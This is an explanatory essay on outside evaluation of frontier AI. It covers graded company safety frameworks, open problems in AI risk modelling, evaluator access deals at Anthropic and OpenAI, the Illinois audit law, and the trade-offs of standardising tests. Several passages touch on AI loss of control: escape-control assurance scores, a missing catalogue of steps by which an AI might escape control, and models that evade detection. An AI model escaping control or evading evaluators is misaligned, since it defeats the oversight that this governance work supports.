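Companies rarely promise to let outsiders check their threat models. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' written policies on 65 criteria. Anthropic stood out because it expected audits of its security arrangements to include independent validation of the threat modelling behind them, but its policy mentioned no similar validation for its main risk areas.

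The overall grades were low, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best commitment among the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%. The companies' plans for treating risk were weakest on processes to assure people that a model won't escape control, where the median was 6%. All twelve scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

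The grades are for written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that the study graded. The grades are harsh partly by design, because the criteria come from industries such as nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. But the gap between 18% and 54% is hard to explain by immature science, because it compares companies only with one another.

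Outside reviewers would also need an agreed idea of what makes a good risk model. The EU code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define the term. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that a risk model may be sufficient for one purpose and inadequate for another. Every risk model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so many current ones in effect give a lower bound on the danger. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but it's a bad basis for declaring that risk is below a threshold, because that requires an estimate closer to the worst case. They therefore expect the field to need several risk models, and they ask for research on how detailed a model must be for each use.

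What counts as agreement between teams depends on what their threat models are for. If one team estimates $10 million of damage a year and another estimates $200 million, they disagree widely about the size of the risk. But if both find that safeguard A prevents more harm than B, and B more than C, they agree on what a company needs to know to decide which safeguard to build first.

Several of the other open problems are technical:

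- Most risk models assume that their parts are independent, though a model that writes good malicious code is probably also good at evading detection. If two steps of an attack each succeed 30% of the time, both succeed 9% of the time if they are independent, and 30% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. A model with five parameters has 10 such pairs to consider, and one with ten has 45.
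- Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against past catastrophes that haven't happened. Trials of human uplift could at least test parts of a risk model.
- Human experts who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce. Some researchers use language models in their place, which is cheap but partly circular when the subject is the danger of language models.
- Cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, from which different teams can build comparable scenarios. Weapons and loss of control have no equivalent.

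The last of these, common names for the steps by which an AI might escape control, is the most relevant to shared standards. Without such names, two teams may not be able to tell whether they are testing the same route. The workshop also favoured updating a risk model when important evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. Two teams that follow this advice would need to agree on which changes are important enough to prompt an update.

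### Access agreements and compulsory audits

Two agreements in late 2026 gave outside evaluators much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

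OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access, each within an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI's arrangement is closer to the open letter's call for several organisations, while Anthropic's gives one organisation a broader view. Neither is clearly better, because an evaluator confined to cybersecurity, however good its work, may never see the monitoring records that would change its conclusion. But if a single organisation has access to everything, no equally informed evaluator can challenge it. If METR's staff at Anthropic and an assessor at OpenAI reach different verdicts, readers will have to work out whether the difference comes from the companies or from the evaluators' access. Both agreements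 depend on the companies' consent, so neither removes the incentive that worries Bak-Coleman.

Evaluation teams also need to state the purpose of outside access. The Frontier Model Forum describes three aims for third-party assessments: confirming a company's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the company lacks. An evaluator confirming a claim should repeat the company's own test, including any mistakes in it, while one adding an independent method should choose a different test. If an evaluator hired only to confirm a claim reports in good faith that the company's numbers are correct, the public may take this as a finding that the company measured the right thing.

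Illinois has gone beyond voluntary agreements. It is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want compulsory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

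An audit is only as demanding as its criteria, so a company with a vague safety framework can easily pass an audit that compares its conduct with that framework. Another problem arises when companies choose their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body would also be well placed to reject audit reports that don't state what decision they are meant to inform.

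### Comparability against a poor measure

There is a strong case for setting standards early. If every company reports its biology tests differently, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous or whether the danger is growing. Safety teams work under severe time pressure before a release, and a checklist can keep them from omitting something basic. A threshold chosen in advance is also harder to adjust to suit the results. McCaslin and colleagues point to medicine, where reporting guidelines for clinical trials have helped readers judge evidence that companies have an interest in presenting favorably.

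A standard can lock in a measure that turns out to be poor. If a rule had required everyone to use the easier version of the virology test in early 2025, the reports would have been comparable but would have missed o3's improvement. Companies might also train their models to do well on a compulsory test. The institutes' network warns that deciding to automate an evaluation already pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. A compulsory automated test would strengthen that pressure, and evaluators would first neglect judgement, restraint and behaviour over long tasks, which matter most for loss of control. As Wallis's challenge implies, the people who write a standard also can't know everything others will later use the results for.

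The two sides are mostly talking about different parts of an evaluation. A rule that reports must state the purpose, the attacker and the amount of elicitation is unlikely to become harmful as models improve, but one that fixes the tasks or the passing score could be out of date within months. It makes sense to standardise the reporting rules now and to treat the rules on tasks and scores as provisional, with version numbers and a review date.

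When evaluators replace a test, they can keep old and new scores partly comparable by running both versions on the same models. METR did this when it changed its time-horizon tasks. Running both versions costs money, and it gets harder once a company has withdrawn its older models.

Illinois may not be able to wait for settled methods, since its auditors will need something to apply in 2028. If they have only reporting rules by then, they can penalise a company that hides how it tested, but they'll have to pass a company that fully describes a bad test. To fail that company, they need authority to judge whether a test is adequate for the claim based on it. That brings back some of the disagreement that standards were supposed to remove, though the auditors and the company would at least be disagreeing about the same question.
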